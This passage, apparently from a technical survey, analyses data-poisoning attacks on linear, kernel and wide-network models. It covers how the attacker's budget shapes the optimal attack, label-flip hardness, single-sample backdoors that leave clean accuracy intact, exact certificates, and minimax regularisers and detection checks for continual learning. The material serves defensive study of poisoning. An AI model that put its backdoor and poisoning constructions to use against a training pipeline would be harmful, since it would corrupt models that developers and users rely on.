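This is the original problem with $SB^{-1}$ in place of $S$. The attacker's best change still lies along a single direction, $\eta=cB^{-1}u$, where $u$ is the top right singular vector of $SB^{-1}$.

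In the regression with features 1 and 2 and labels 2 and 4, the best attack under a limit on total squared size puts 80% of the budget into the features. Now suppose the budget multiplies feature changes by four before squaring them, and leaves label changes as they are. The best change becomes proportional to $(-0.025,\,-0.05,\,0.2,\,0.4)$, with the features listed first, and the features account for only 1.5% of the change's unweighted squared size.

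If the attacker cannot alter an entry, we delete its column from $S$. If some combination of changes uses none of the budget and has a non-zero gain, the damage has no limit.

The choice of $B$ can matter more than the model, because any direction with a non-zero gain is the best attack for some $B$. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) proved a similar result in *SHERLOC* for attacks on the inputs of a trained linear model. They showed that some limit on the attacker's capabilities makes any given attack optimal, whatever the attacker knows and wants. A defender therefore cannot infer the attacker's limits from a single observed attack alone.

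### A separate cap on every direction

Consider again a random attack with mean zero and covariance $C$. Suppose the attacker must keep the variance at or below $\varepsilon$ in every direction, perhaps because a monitor flags any single pattern of change that grows too large. Then

$$\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(SCS^\top)\le\tfrac12\varepsilon\|S\|_F^2 .$$

The attacker reaches this bound with $C=\varepsilon I$, adding independent noise of variance $\varepsilon$ to every entry. Knowing $S$ does not help the attacker, because this noise is already the best attack. The damage depends on the sum of the squared gains.

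In the three-direction regression without a penalty, 97% of this damage comes through the weakest data direction. With a ridge penalty of $n\lambda=9$, the squared gains for label changes are 0.0084, 0.0278 and 0.0029. The largest is 71% of the sum, so a defence that removed it completely would leave 29% of the damage.

An attacker may face this cap and a limit $M$ on the total as well. If $M/\varepsilon$ is a whole number $k$, the best attack fills the top direction up to $\varepsilon$, then the next, and so on until the budget runs out. The damage is

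$$\tfrac12\varepsilon\,(\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2).$$

With $k=1$, the whole budget goes to the top direction, as before. Once $k$ reaches the rank of $S$, the limit on the total no longer affects the damage. The original result therefore holds only if the attacker can put all of $M$ into one direction.

### A spectral-norm limit on the features

Suppose the attacker changes the feature matrix by $\Delta$, where the largest singular value of $\Delta$, $\|\Delta\|_2$, is at most $\varepsilon$. The change can reach this limit in several perpendicular directions at once, so its total squared size may be well above $\varepsilon^2$.

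For small changes in least squares, the movement of the weights along a unit vector $z$ is, up to sign, the inner product of $\Delta$ with the matrix $ra^\top+(Xa)w^\top$ from the section on linear regression. That matrix has at most two non-zero singular values. If the total squared size is limited, the attacker splits the budget between the two components in proportion to the squares of their singular values. With a spectral-norm limit, the attacker gives both components the full strength $\varepsilon$, and the weights move along $z$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the two singular values.

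In the three-direction example with weights $(1,0,0)$ and residuals of length 5, the singular values for the third weight are 20 and 2. The attacker can move that weight by $22\varepsilon$ when the spectral norm of the perturbation is limited to $\varepsilon$, compared with $20.1\varepsilon$ when the Frobenius norm has the same limit. The ratio between these shifts is at most $\sqrt2$ because the matrix has rank at most two.

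In *Data Poisoning for Linear Models*, Narang, Sinha and colleagues found an exact solution for changes of any size, but their attacker maximises the training loss on the poisoned data rather than the error on clean data. They pose the problem for ridge regression, but their exact solution is for least squares without the penalty.

After training, the total squared loss equals the squared length of the part of $y$ that is perpendicular to every feature column. The attacker therefore looks for a pattern $u$ of length 1 across the examples that lies close to $y$, and alters the features so that no column has any component along $u$. The smallest change that does this is

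$$\Delta=-uu^\top X_0 ,$$

where $X_0$ is the clean feature matrix. Its spectral norm is $\|X_0^\top u\|$, so the whole problem reduces to

$$\max_u\; u^\top y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|u\|=1,\;\;\|X_0^\top u\|\le\varepsilon .$$

If $\|X_0^\top y\|\le\varepsilon\|y\|$, the attacker can point $u$ straight along $y$, and the features then explain nothing. Otherwise, let $s_i$ be the singular values of $X_0$, with zeros for patterns that the features cannot produce, and let $d_i$ be the component of $y$ along the $i$-th left singular vector. As long as the clean model does not fit the labels perfectly, the components of $u$ are proportional to $d_i/(1+\rho s_i^2)$, where the positive number $\rho$ solves

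$$\sum_i\frac{s_i^2d_i^2}{(1+\rho s_i^2)^2}=\varepsilon^2\sum_i\frac{d_i^2}{(1+\rho s_i^2)^2}.$$

Solving this takes a line search over the single number $\rho$ instead of a search over every entry of the feature matrix.

In the example above, the clean training loss is 25. A change with $\varepsilon=1$ raises it to 35.7, and one with $\varepsilon=8.94$ raises it to 125, the total squared size of the labels. The weakest data direction does not matter here, because the labels do not depend on it. The optimal change has rank one, so its spectral and Frobenius norms are equal. The same change is therefore optimal when the total squared size is limited to $\varepsilon^2$, so the two budgets are equivalent for this goal.

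Narang and colleagues concluded that the best change seems to project the data into a lower-rank space, based on a plot with one feature in which the points moved toward zero. The exact solution supports this in a limited sense, because it puts every feature column in the space perpendicular to $u$, which has one dimension fewer than the number of examples. But the rank of the feature matrix usually stays the same if the labels contain noise, because $u$ is then not a combination of the columns.

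Narang and colleagues used 100 synthetic points with 10 features and label noise of standard deviation 0.1 in their experiments. They limited the change to each point and tested convex approximations rather than the exact solution. The points had an average length of 3.06, and changes of up to 0.5 per point raised the training loss from below 10 to almost 100. The resulting weights also did badly on the original data, except when the limit was about 1.0, where they did well again. The researchers could not explain this exception, but it shows that an attack on the training loss need not damage performance on clean data.

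### A limit on each label

Suppose a reviewer would notice any label that changes by more than $\tau$, so the attacker must keep $|\eta_i|\le\tau$ for every label. The allowed changes form a cube. Because the damage is a convex function of these changes, it is largest at a corner of the cube, where every label moves up or down by the full $\tau$.

With $n$ labels there are $2^n$ corners, and finding the best one is hard in general. The problem includes max-cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a network in two so that as many links as possible cross the split. But for a fixed number of parameters $p$, only about $n^{p-1}$ corners can be optimal, so the search remains manageable for small models.

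The best corner can differ from the top direction even in its signs. Take three labels and two parameters, with

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.2&-0.2\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the sensitivity matrix of least squares for three examples with features $(0.490,\,0)$, $(0.049,\,0.5)$ and $(-0.049,\,0.5)$, when all parameter errors count equally. The top direction is proportional to $(10,\,1,\,-1)$, so 98% of its squared size is on the first label.

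| Change, in units of $\tau$ | Squared parameter error, in units of $\tau^2$ |
|---|---|
| Top direction, scaled to fit the cube: $(1,\,0.1,\,-0.1)$ | 4.16 |
| Signs of the top direction: $(1,\,1,\,-1)$ | 5.76 |
| Random signs, on average | 6.08 |
| Best corner: $(1,\,1,\,1)$ | 8.00 |

Copying the signs of the top direction is worse than choosing signs at random. At a corner, each label's own contribution is the same whichever way it moves, so the choice of signs affects only the interactions between labels. The second and third labels reinforce each other when they move in the same direction. The top direction gives them opposite signs for a small gain on the first parameter, which makes sense only when the attacker can put nearly the whole budget into the first label.

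The problem is easy for a single test prediction, because the sensitivity matrix is just one row $a^\top$. The attacker moves each label by $\tau$ in the direction of the sign of $a_i$, which shifts the prediction by $\tau\sum_i|a_i|$. The sum of the absolute weights therefore replaces the Euclidean length of the row.

### A limit on the number of examples

If the attacker may change only one label but by any amount $t$, the weights in ridge regression move by

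$$t\,(X^\top X+n\lambda I)^{-1}x_i .$$

The damage has no upper limit unless $x_i$ is zero, even with the earlier ridge penalty. In the two-example regression, raising the second label by 1,000 raises the slope by 400 without the penalty and by 200 with it.

With squared loss, a limit on the number of changed labels therefore does little to limit the damage unless the size of the changes is also limited. If the total squared size is at most $M$ and at most $k$ labels may change, the attacker's best choice is the $k$ columns of $S$ that form the submatrix with the largest top singular value. With $k=1$, this is the longest column. In the three-label example, changing the best single label does 98% as much damage as the attack with no limit on the number of labels. If only one pattern of changes had any effect, and it were spread evenly over 100 labels, changing a single label would do 1% as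 much damage.

An attacker who may add a whole example has even more power. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, credit Hoang with showing that one added example can make a linear or logistic regression learn any weights the attacker chooses. This works because the added example's gradient can cancel the gradient of all the others at those weights. Hoang's attacker must know all the training data.

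Peinemann and colleagues proved that a backdoor needs one example and much less knowledge. Suppose no clean example has any component along a direction $u$. The attacker adds the example $\alpha u$ with label 1, which gives the ridge model a weight along $u$ of

$$\frac{\alpha}{n\lambda+\alpha^2}.$$

This is the trigger formula from the section on kernel models with $m=1$. At test time, the attacker adds enough of $u$ to an input to raise its prediction to 1. The poison leaves predictions on clean inputs exactly as they were, because training splits into separate problems for the part of the weights along $u$ and for the rest.

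The result depends on the attacker being able to choose the trigger's size at test time. With $n\lambda=10$ and $\alpha=10$, the weight is 0.091, so the attacker needs a trigger of size 11 to shift a prediction by 1. If the trigger had to stay at size 1, the single poison would shift the prediction by only 0.091.

Clean data that vary along $u$ make the attack harder. The attacker has to estimate the mean and variance of the total length of all clean examples along $u$, and the poison must be large enough to outweigh that total. Suppose labels and predictions lie between $-1$ and 1, the regularisation constant is 1, and the attacker wants the model to predict at least 0.5 on the poison. The proof shows that a poison of length just over 1 is enough in an unused direction. If each of 10,000 clean examples has length 0.1 along $u$, the sufficient length is about 4,000. Shorter poisons may also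 work.

On real data, Peinemann and colleagues used the direction of smallest variance. They added one poison to each of four datasets, and every test input with the trigger then received the attacker's label. The squared error on clean inputs rose from 0.165 to 0.166 for voice measurements from Parkinson's patients. Clean accuracy fell from 82.9% to 81.8% for spam detection and from 92.5% to 92.4% for phishing detection.

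The sensitivity matrix does not describe this attack, just as it does not describe adding examples in linear regression. In both cases, the model is most vulnerable along the directions least represented in the clean data.

### Counting label flips

In classification with labels $+1$ and $-1$, a natural budget is the number of flipped labels. If the prediction for a test point is $\sum_i a_iy_i$ and the weights $a_i$ do not depend on the labels, flipping a label subtracts twice that example's contribution, $a_iy_i$, from the prediction. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that the best attack on a positive prediction flips the largest positive contributions first. With contributions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and $-0.1$, the prediction is 1.1. One flip lowers it to 0.3 and a second to $-0.3$, so the attacker needs two flips to change the class.

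Finding the fewest label flips is much harder if the attacker can choose any classifier that fits the altered labels. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* defines robustness as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and assigns a chosen test point to the attacker's target class. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

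The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which is to find the smallest set of nodes in a network that touches every link. Each node becomes a negative example with one feature. Each link becomes a positive example with the features of its two end nodes and one extra feature. The test point has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it to be negative. A link example can stay positive only if the attacker flips at least one of its end nodes, so the fewest flips correspond to the smallest vertex cover.

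As printed, this argument works only for classifiers without an intercept. With an intercept, the rule "positive if at least two features are present" fits all the examples and achieves the attacker's goal without any flips. Adding enough all-zero examples with positive labels repairs the proof by forcing the intercept to be non-negative.

The exact number is infeasible to compute for large datasets, so the paper computes bounds. For the lower bound, it splits the training data into small groups, finds the fewest flips within each and adds them up. For the upper bound, it trains a classifier on the data plus many copies of the test point with the attacker's label, then counts how many original examples the classifier gets wrong.

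On 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from 1% to 31% of the training labels, and the lower bounds were often close to zero. For a census dataset with 80,136 training examples, the average lower bound was 87 label flips and the average upper bound was 2,542. For a set of handwritten digits with 1,404 examples, they were 0.03 and 10.8.

An attack can fail even when the upper bound is low, because the developer's training may not pick the classifier the attacker needs. When the team made the flips and retrained, the test point received the attacker's class about 17% of the time on the digits and 33% on the census data. On a set of tweets, the rate was 99% or higher with both text representations they tried.

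### Certificates for wide networks

A certificate proves that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. An exact certificate gives the true limit of the model's robustness, which an incomplete one may understate. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) presented the first exact poisoning certificate for neural networks.

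They replaced the wide network with the support vector machine that it matches in the infinite-width limit, and the training step with the equations that any trained solution must satisfy. Adding a yes-or-no variable for each label gave a mixed-integer linear program with the same worst case as the original problem. On the Karate Club network, a small social network often used for testing, flipping a single label cut the accuracy of a standard graph neural network by 50%.

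Sabanayagam and colleagues also certified all test points together, since an attacker has to choose one set of flips for the whole test set. For most of the networks they tried, worst-case accuracy levelled off at intermediate numbers of flips. Under the quadratic formula for small changes, damage grows in proportion to the budget and never levels off.

The program can handle only a few hundred labelled examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues removed this limit for strongly regularised networks, in which the weights do not depend on the labels and the largest-first attack is optimal. On CIFAR-10, they certified some test images against 1,000 label flips (2% of the training labels), while an earlier method certified none beyond 500.

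That earlier method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. One flip can affect only one vote, but the certificate is calculated as if one flip were always enough to change it. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculated how many flips each model could withstand. With kernel regression on CIFAR-10 and 10 parts, half of the correctly classified test images were safe against at least 219 flips. With 1,000 parts, this fell to 173. On MNIST, it fell from 356 with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200.

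These numbers apply to simpler models than typical neural networks. The CIFAR-10 network had one infinitely wide hidden layer with no non-linear activation, so it was a linear model on features from a pretrained network. The certificate also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the images used to train the pretrained network.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* covers changes to the features, with a separate limit on how much each example can change. It bounds every entry of the kernel matrix and then solves a mixed-integer program. The entries generally cannot all reach their bounds at once, so the certificate is sound, but it can miss robust predictions. For small changes, the certificate's bound on the damage was close to the damage done by the best attacks found, but the gap was wider for large changes. In a two-class citation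 network with 20 labelled papers, the method still certified some predictions when the attacker could change the features of all 20, which would have been impossible without a limit on the size of those changes.

### How the budget determines the attack

The table covers small changes to existing data, except where it mentions an added example or unlimited size.

| Budget | Best attack | What determines the damage |
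|---|---|---|
| Total squared size | The top singular direction of $S$ | Largest singular value of $S$ |
| Weighted total, with price matrix $B$ | One direction, adjusted for price | Largest singular value of $SB^{-1}$ |
| Variance cap $\varepsilon$ in every direction | Equal noise in every direction | Sum of the squared singular values of $S$ |
| Variance cap $\varepsilon$ and total $M=k\varepsilon$ | The top $k$ directions, each up to the cap | Sum of the $k$ largest squared singular values of $S$ |
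| Spectral norm of the feature change, one least-squares weight | Up to two components, both at full strength | Sum of the singular values of that weight's row of $S$, arranged as a matrix |
| Separate limit on each label | Every label moves by the full amount, up or down | Largest output of $S$ over all sign patterns |
| One label, unlimited size | Any label that affects the model | Whether $S$ has a non-zero column |
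| At most $r$ flips, one prediction with fixed weights | The largest contributions first | Sum of the $r$ largest contributions, from the single row of $S$ and the labels |
| One added example, unlimited size | For a backdoor, a direction the clean data do not use | Variation in the clean data, not $S$ |

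## A regulariser that caps the largest singular value

When the attacker's budget limits the total squared size of the changes, the worst damage depends only on the largest singular value of the sensitivity matrix. A developer can shrink that value by keeping the model closer to its previous parameters, but the model then learns less from clean data. Hu and Duan treat this trade-off as a game between developer and attacker, and solve it exactly for a class of linear regression problems. The solution lowers the largest singular values to a common cap and leaves the smaller ones unchanged.

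### The game

For each task in the sequence, the developer chooses a regulariser $H_t$, and the attacker then decides how to use a budget $M$ to poison the task's data. The attacker tries to maximise the excess risk and the developer tries to minimise it, so the game is zero-sum. The developer does not know which tasks the attacker will poison, so they prepare for an attack on every one.

A strong regulariser keeps new data, poisoned or clean, from moving the model far, but this biases the model towards its old parameters. If those parameters are wrong, the penalty preserves their errors, and if the new task calls for different parameters, the penalty slows the adjustment. Hu and Duan's general objective adds both effects to the attack term of their Proposition 2.4. This objective involves many high-dimensional quantities that the developer would have to estimate, so Hu and Duan turn to linear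 regression for a closed form.

There they assume that all tasks share the same true weights, that the clean labels carry independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that the attacker changes only the labels, by amounts that average to zero. They also assume that the matrices $X_t^\top X_t$ of all tasks commute, so the examples vary along the same perpendicular directions $q_j$ in every task, though the amount of variation $s_j$ may differ. The risk is again the expected squared distance between the trained and true weights, without the factor of one half used earlier.

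The problem now splits into one small problem per direction. Along $q_j$, the new model is a weighted average of the old model and the least-squares fit to the new task. If the penalty in that direction is $\lambda_j$, the old model gets the weight

$$c_j=\frac{n\lambda_j}{s_j^2+n\lambda_j}.$$

Let $R_j$ be the expected squared error of the old model along $q_j$, and $m_j$ the part of the budget that the attacker spends there. After training, the expected squared error is

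$$c_j^2R_j+g_j^2(\sigma^2+m_j),\qquad g_j=\frac{s_j}{s_j^2+n\lambda_j},$$

where $g_j$ is the gain for label changes from the section on linear regression. A larger $\lambda_j$ lowers the gain but raises $c_j$, so more of the old error remains. The developer picks the penalties to minimise the sum of these errors over all directions. The attacker picks the $m_j$, which add up to at most $M$, to maximise it.

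### How the cap works

Without an attacker, the best penalty is $n\lambda_j=\sigma^2/R_j$. The developer trusts the new data less when the labels are noisy, and more when the old model is poor. The resulting gain is $1/\beta_j$, where

$$\beta_j=s_j+\frac{\sigma^2}{R_js_j}.$$

For any other gain, the clean error rises by $R_js_j\beta_j\,(g_j-1/\beta_j)^2$.

An attacker who faces fixed penalties puts the whole budget into the direction with the largest gain, which adds $M\max_j g_j^2$ to the risk. Lowering any other gain would reduce accuracy without reducing this damage. The developer should therefore choose a cap, written $1/A$, lower every gain above it to exactly $1/A$, and leave the others at their clean optimum. Some protection is worthwhile for any positive budget, because a small reduction below the clean optimum barely raises the clean error, which is flat there, but lowers the damage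 in proportion to the size of the reduction.

The best cap balances the two effects. Proposition 5.2 gives it as

$$A=\frac{M+\sum_j(R_js_j^2+\sigma^2)}{\sum_jR_js_j},$$

where both sums run over the protected set, the directions with $\beta_j<A$. To find this set, the developer sorts the directions by $\beta_j$ and adds them in order for as long as the condition holds. The penalties are

$$n\lambda_j=\begin{cases}s_j(A-s_j) & \text{in the protected set,}\\ \sigma^2/R_j & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

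If the old model has no error along $q_j$, the penalty there is infinite and the model never moves in that direction. If the current task has no variation along $q_j$, any positive penalty works, because neither the clean labels nor the attacker can move the model in that direction.

The protected set does not always contain the directions in which the data vary least. When all $R_j$ are equal, the ordinary penalty is the same in every direction. The clean gain then peaks at $s_j=\sigma/\sqrt{R_j}$, as under ridge, and is already small in directions where $s_j$ is much smaller.

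### A worked example

Suppose the noise variance is $\sigma^2=1$, the budget is $M=5$, and three directions have $s=1$, 2 and 10. The old model has an expected squared error of 1 in each direction, and the values of $\beta_j$ are 2, 2.5 and 10.1. If the developer protected only the first direction, $A$ would be 7, which is above $\beta_2=2.5$, so the developer must also protect the second. Protecting both gives $A=12/3=4$, which is below $\beta_3=10.1$, so the third direction stays unprotected.

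| | $s=1$ | $s=2$ | $s=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty $n\lambda$, no attacker expected | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.099 |
| Clean error after training | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.010 |
| Penalty $n\lambda$, minimax | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Gain | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.099 |
| Clean error after training | 0.625 | 0.313 | 0.010 |

With the ordinary penalties, the clean risk is 0.71 and the best attack adds $5\times0.5^2=1.25$, for a total of 1.96. With the minimax penalties, the clean risk rises to 0.95, but the best attack adds only $5\times0.25^2=0.31$, for a total of 1.26. The minimax penalties therefore raise the clean risk by about a third and lower the worst-case risk by 36%.

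Whether the minimax penalties are worth using depends on how much of the assumed budget the attacker has. If the attack goes into the first direction, they give the lower risk once the true budget exceeds about 1.27, a quarter of the assumed one, and the higher risk below that. The protected set also depends on the assumed budget $M$. It contains only the first direction when $M$ is below 0.5 and all three when $M$ is above 23.3. As $M$ grows without limit, all the gains fall towards zero and the model stops learning.

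### Why the attacker now spreads the budget

In the example, the attacker can put all 5 units into the first direction, put all 5 into the second, or use any mixture of the two. The damage is 0.31 in each case because the minimax regulariser has made the two largest singular values equal.

Only one division is part of an equilibrium, however. In an equilibrium, the developer's penalties must also be the best reply to what the attacker does. If the attacker spends $m_j$ in a direction and the developer knows it, the best penalty there is $n\lambda_j=(\sigma^2+m_j)/R_j$, as if the labels were simply noisier. Setting this equal to the minimax penalty gives

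$$m_j=R_js_j(A-\beta_j)$$

for the protected directions and zero for the rest. These are the multipliers in Hu and Duan's proof, and they add up to $M$.

The formula works like water filling a row of connected tanks, one per direction, with floors at height $\beta_j$ and widths $R_js_j$. If the tanks hold $M$ units of water in total, the water settles at height $A$, and the amount in each tank is what the attacker allocates to that direction. In the example, the floors are at 2, 2.5 and 10.1, the widths are 1, 2 and 10, and five units of water settle at height 4. The first tank holds 2 units, the second holds 3, and the third stays empty.

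This is consistent with the result that the whole budget goes to one direction, which describes the attacker's best reply to fixed penalties. That result still holds here, since either protected direction is a best reply. Splitting the budget matters when the developer can anticipate the attack. If the developer knew that the whole budget would go to the first direction, a penalty of 6 there would hold the total risk to 1.07, and the developer could hold it to 1.11 if the whole budget went to the second. Against the split of 2 and 3, the developer cannot get the risk below 1.26, which is also the most the attacker can achieve against the minimax penalties.

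If the attacker's noise had a separate variance cap $\varepsilon$ in every direction, the best attack would be to add equal noise to all of them. There would be no protected set, and the developer would just replace $\sigma^2$ with $\sigma^2+\varepsilon$ in the ordinary penalty.

### A sequence of tasks

The errors left after one task become the $R_j$ of the next. The developer cannot observe these errors, so in Hu and Duan's method the developer calculates them from the formulas, assuming a worst-case attack on every task. Hu and Duan describe the result as a uniform upper bound on the risk.

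Because the protected directions are tied, the attacker's best replies all do the same damage on the current task, but they leave the error in different directions. If the developer's calculation uses the equilibrium split while the attacker keeps striking the weakest direction, the attacker gains over time, because later data correct errors in that direction most slowly. The table shows the example's task repeated with the same features each time. Its last column gives the results for the ordinary penalties, which grow with the data seen so far, against an attack on the weakest direction.

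| Tasks | Risk the developer calculates | Risk if the attacker always strikes the weakest direction | Ordinary penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

After ten tasks, the true risk can exceed the calculated risk by about a fifth, but it is still lower than under the ordinary penalties. The calculation bounds the risk only if attackers keep to the equilibrium split or do no more harm than that split would.

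Theorem 5.3 compares the two methods as the number of tasks $T$ grows. The benchmark sets the penalty to

$$n_t\lambda_j=\frac{\sigma^2}{W}+\sum_{\text{earlier tasks}}s_j^2,$$

where $W$ is an upper bound on the squared length of the true weights. Zhao and colleagues had proved that this choice minimises an upper bound on the risk when nobody attacks, and in this setting it is equivalent to elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard continual learning method that penalises changes to parameters that earlier tasks relied on.

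For the minimax regulariser, the part of the bound that comes from the protected set is

$$\frac{M+k\sigma^2}{T\big(\sum_jf_js_j\big)^2},$$

where $k$ is the number of protected directions and $f_j$ is the share of the protected set's error that lies along $q_j$. The benchmark's bound has the term from the section on linear regression instead, $M/(T\,s_{\min}^2)$, where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero $s_j$. The unprotected directions contribute ordinary noise terms. Hu and Duan conclude that their method converges faster, because an average of the $s_j$ replaces the smallest one.

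The theorem assumes a stationary case, in which the protected set stays fixed and the $s_j$ and $f_j$ settle to constant values. It also compares upper bounds rather than the risks themselves. Substituting the equilibrium attack's $m_j$ into the error formula shows that each task multiplies the error in a protected direction by $1-s_j/A$. The error shrinks fastest where $s_j$ is large, so eventually almost all of it lies in the weakest direction, whose share $f_j$ approaches 1. The average $\sum_jf_js_j$ then equals $s_{\min}$, and to leading order the new bound is no better than the benchmark's.

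This happens because the benchmark gives every task equal weight when all tasks have the same features, and equal weights are also the best way to average out an attack of constant strength, whatever that strength is. The minimax regulariser helps early on, when the model has seen few tasks and a single poisoned one can change it a lot. In the example, it lowers the calculated risk by 36% after one task, 33% after ten and roughly 9% after a hundred.

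### Experiments with frequent attacks

Hu and Duan first tested the regulariser on synthetic regression problems with eight parameters, ten tasks and 20 examples per task. The noise variance was 1 and the budget was 10. In each task, the largest singular value of the features was 10, the smallest was 0.1 and the rest lay between 1 and 3. Random rotations gave every task different directions, so the matrices did not commute and the closed form did not apply. Hu and Duan therefore searched numerically for the full matrix $H_t$, which has 36 free entries at this size.

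The simulated attacker added a random multiple of the top singular direction to the labels, with variance $M$. Over 500 simulations, the average squared parameter error fell faster with the minimax regulariser than with the benchmark. This result supports the method in a case the closed form does not cover. The simulations used only ten tasks, so they test the early phase, where the example above also shows the largest advantage.

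The second test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Hu and Duan shuffled its 50,000 training images and split them into 100 tasks of 500. A pretrained vision transformer turned each image into 768 features. They froze this network and trained only a linear classifier on top. The attacker could poison every task, with a budget of 2,000 per task, which allowed an average squared change of 4 per example. It computed the changes by solving the attacker's side of the game.

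Hu and Duan compared the minimax regulariser with EWC and with iCaRL, a method that stores a few old examples and mixes them into each new task. In this comparison, iCaRL stored five images per class and used no penalty on parameter changes. Under attack, accuracy rose faster with the minimax regulariser than with EWC, and iCaRL did much worse than either. Hu and Duan attribute iCaRL's result to the missing penalty, which would otherwise limit how far poisoned data can move the model in its most sensitive directions. They present the accuracies as curves and do not quantify the improvement.

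The theory assumes squared error and training to the exact solution, but the experiment's classifier minimised cross-entropy with a gradient method for ten passes over each task. The defence still helped, which suggests that it does not depend closely on those assumptions. However, the comparison did not include EWC with a uniformly stronger penalty, so part of the benefit may come from regularising more rather than from choosing where to regularise.

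### Attacks that no regulariser can absorb

The minimax regulariser handles frequent attacks if the changes have a mean of zero and the budget per task grows more slowly than the number of tasks, $T$. Theorem 3.1 shows that both conditions are necessary in general. If the attacker can poison a fixed share of all tasks, and either the changes have a non-zero mean or the budget per task grows at least in proportion to $T$, there are problems in which no regulariser of this kind guarantees that the risk goes to zero.

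The proof needs only a one-parameter model. Each task supplies one noisy observation of the true value $w^*$, and the new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the observation. Suppose the attacker adds the same constant $\Delta$ to every observation. If the penalties are so strong that the starting value never loses its influence, the estimate keeps its initial error even without an attack. If they are weaker, the estimate converges to $w^*+\Delta$. No choice of penalty avoids this, because the poisoned data are indistinguishable from clean data with true value $w^*+\Delta$.

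The final estimate is a weighted sum of all $T$ observations. Once the starting value has lost its influence, the weights add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest, at $1/T$, when they are all equal. A zero-mean attack therefore adds at least $M/T$ to the risk. This lower bound goes to zero as $T$ grows if the budget is fixed, but not if the budget grows as fast as $T$.

The proof assumes that the attacker poisons every task and that the penalties are fixed in advance. If the attacker shifts only a random share $\rho$ of the tasks, the same calculation gives an average bias of $\rho\Delta$. This calculation does not cover penalties that depend on the data, so a developer who could recognise a poisoned minority might still do better.

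### A check for rare, large attacks

For attacks on a small, fixed number of tasks, Hu and Duan propose a separate defence that rejects suspicious tasks. Rejecting a task amounts to an infinite penalty, since the model does not change.

An unusually large change in the parameters is an ambiguous warning sign, because a poisoned task may have pulled a good model away or a clean task may have pulled a corrupted model back. To remove this ambiguity, the check combines the last two parameter changes so that the influence of the model before them cancels and the score depends only on the two latest tasks. If the score is too high, the developer discards both updates and returns to the earlier model.

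Theorem 4.4 bounds the risk in the linear setting, with changes to the labels only and the benchmark regulariser. If the attacker poisons $K$ tasks and the developer accepts a probability $\epsilon$ of ever rejecting a clean one, the final risk is of order

$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon T}.$$

The threshold for the score rises with $\sqrt T$, so an undetected attack can shift a task's own solution by order $\sqrt T$. Each task has a weight of order $1/T$ in the final model, so the squared effect of the shift is of order $1/T$. The result requires a fixed proportion of the tasks to contain data in every direction.

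The proof also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the next task's features. It limits the attacker to changes that would go undetected even if the next task were the one that exposed them most clearly. An attacker willing to risk detection could exceed this limit and still go undetected if the next task overlapped little with the poisoned one.

Hu and Duan tested the check by poisoning 10 of 100 tasks, once on the CIFAR-100 features and once with a small convolutional network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They flagged any score above 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores. On CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 to every feature of every example in a poisoned task, a total squared change of 38.4 million, or 19,200 times the budget in the frequent attacks. The check caught every attack on both datasets, and on CIFAR-100 the accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained without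 attacks. Changes this large are easy to detect, so the test does not show how well the check would find attacks near its threshold.

The CIFAR-100 accuracy under attack showed little sign of a problem, although the scores had clear peaks. EWC did better than iCaRL under frequent attacks, but iCaRL did better here because its stored clean examples limited how far the poisoned data shifted the model.

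### Robust least squares

Statisticians and numerical analysts had linked worst-case data errors to penalties long before this work. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) looked for the weights that minimise training error when the data changes in the worst way within a known bound. They showed that this method can be interpreted as ridge regression with a rigorous rule for setting the penalty. Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997) independently solved a similar problem in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*.

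Their derivation is short. Suppose the features may change by a matrix with spectral norm at most $\rho$ and the labels by a vector of length at most $\tau$. For fixed weights $w$, the largest possible residual is

$$\|Xw-y\|+\rho\|w\|+\tau .$$

The worst change to the features has rank one. It is proportional to $(Xw-y)\,w^\top$, and so moves every prediction further from its label. Minimising the expression gives, except in some boundary cases, the usual ridge solution for the total squared error, with a penalty of strength

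$$\alpha=\rho\,\frac{\|Xw-y\|}{\|w\|}.$$

Since $w$ itself depends on $\alpha$, one has to solve an equation in one unknown to find the penalty.

In the two-example regression with the second label raised to 5, least squares gives a slope of 2.4. The robust slope is 2.3 for $\rho=1$, with $\alpha=0.22$, and 2.0 for $\rho=2$, with $\alpha=1$. Once $\rho$ reaches 2.23, the robust slope is zero, because the features could then be so wrong that using them no longer reduces the worst-case error.

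In *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) showed how the form of the penalty depends on the limit on the changes. For example, if each column of the feature matrix may change by a vector of length at most $\rho$, the penalty is $\rho$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as in the lasso. They also proved that the exact correspondence between limit and penalty fails for some combinations of limit and loss.

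In robust least squares, the developer fixes the weights before the worst-case data are chosen, whereas in the poisoning game the attacker changes the data before the developer trains on them. This difference matters most for the labels. The label bound $\tau$ adds the same amount to the residual for all weights, so the solution of Chandrasekaran and colleagues does not depend on it. In Hu and Duan's game, the attacker changes only the labels, so a penalty from robust least squares may give little protection. In the two-example regression with $\rho=1$, the penalty lowers the gain for label changes only from 0.447 to 0.429.

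### H-infinity estimation

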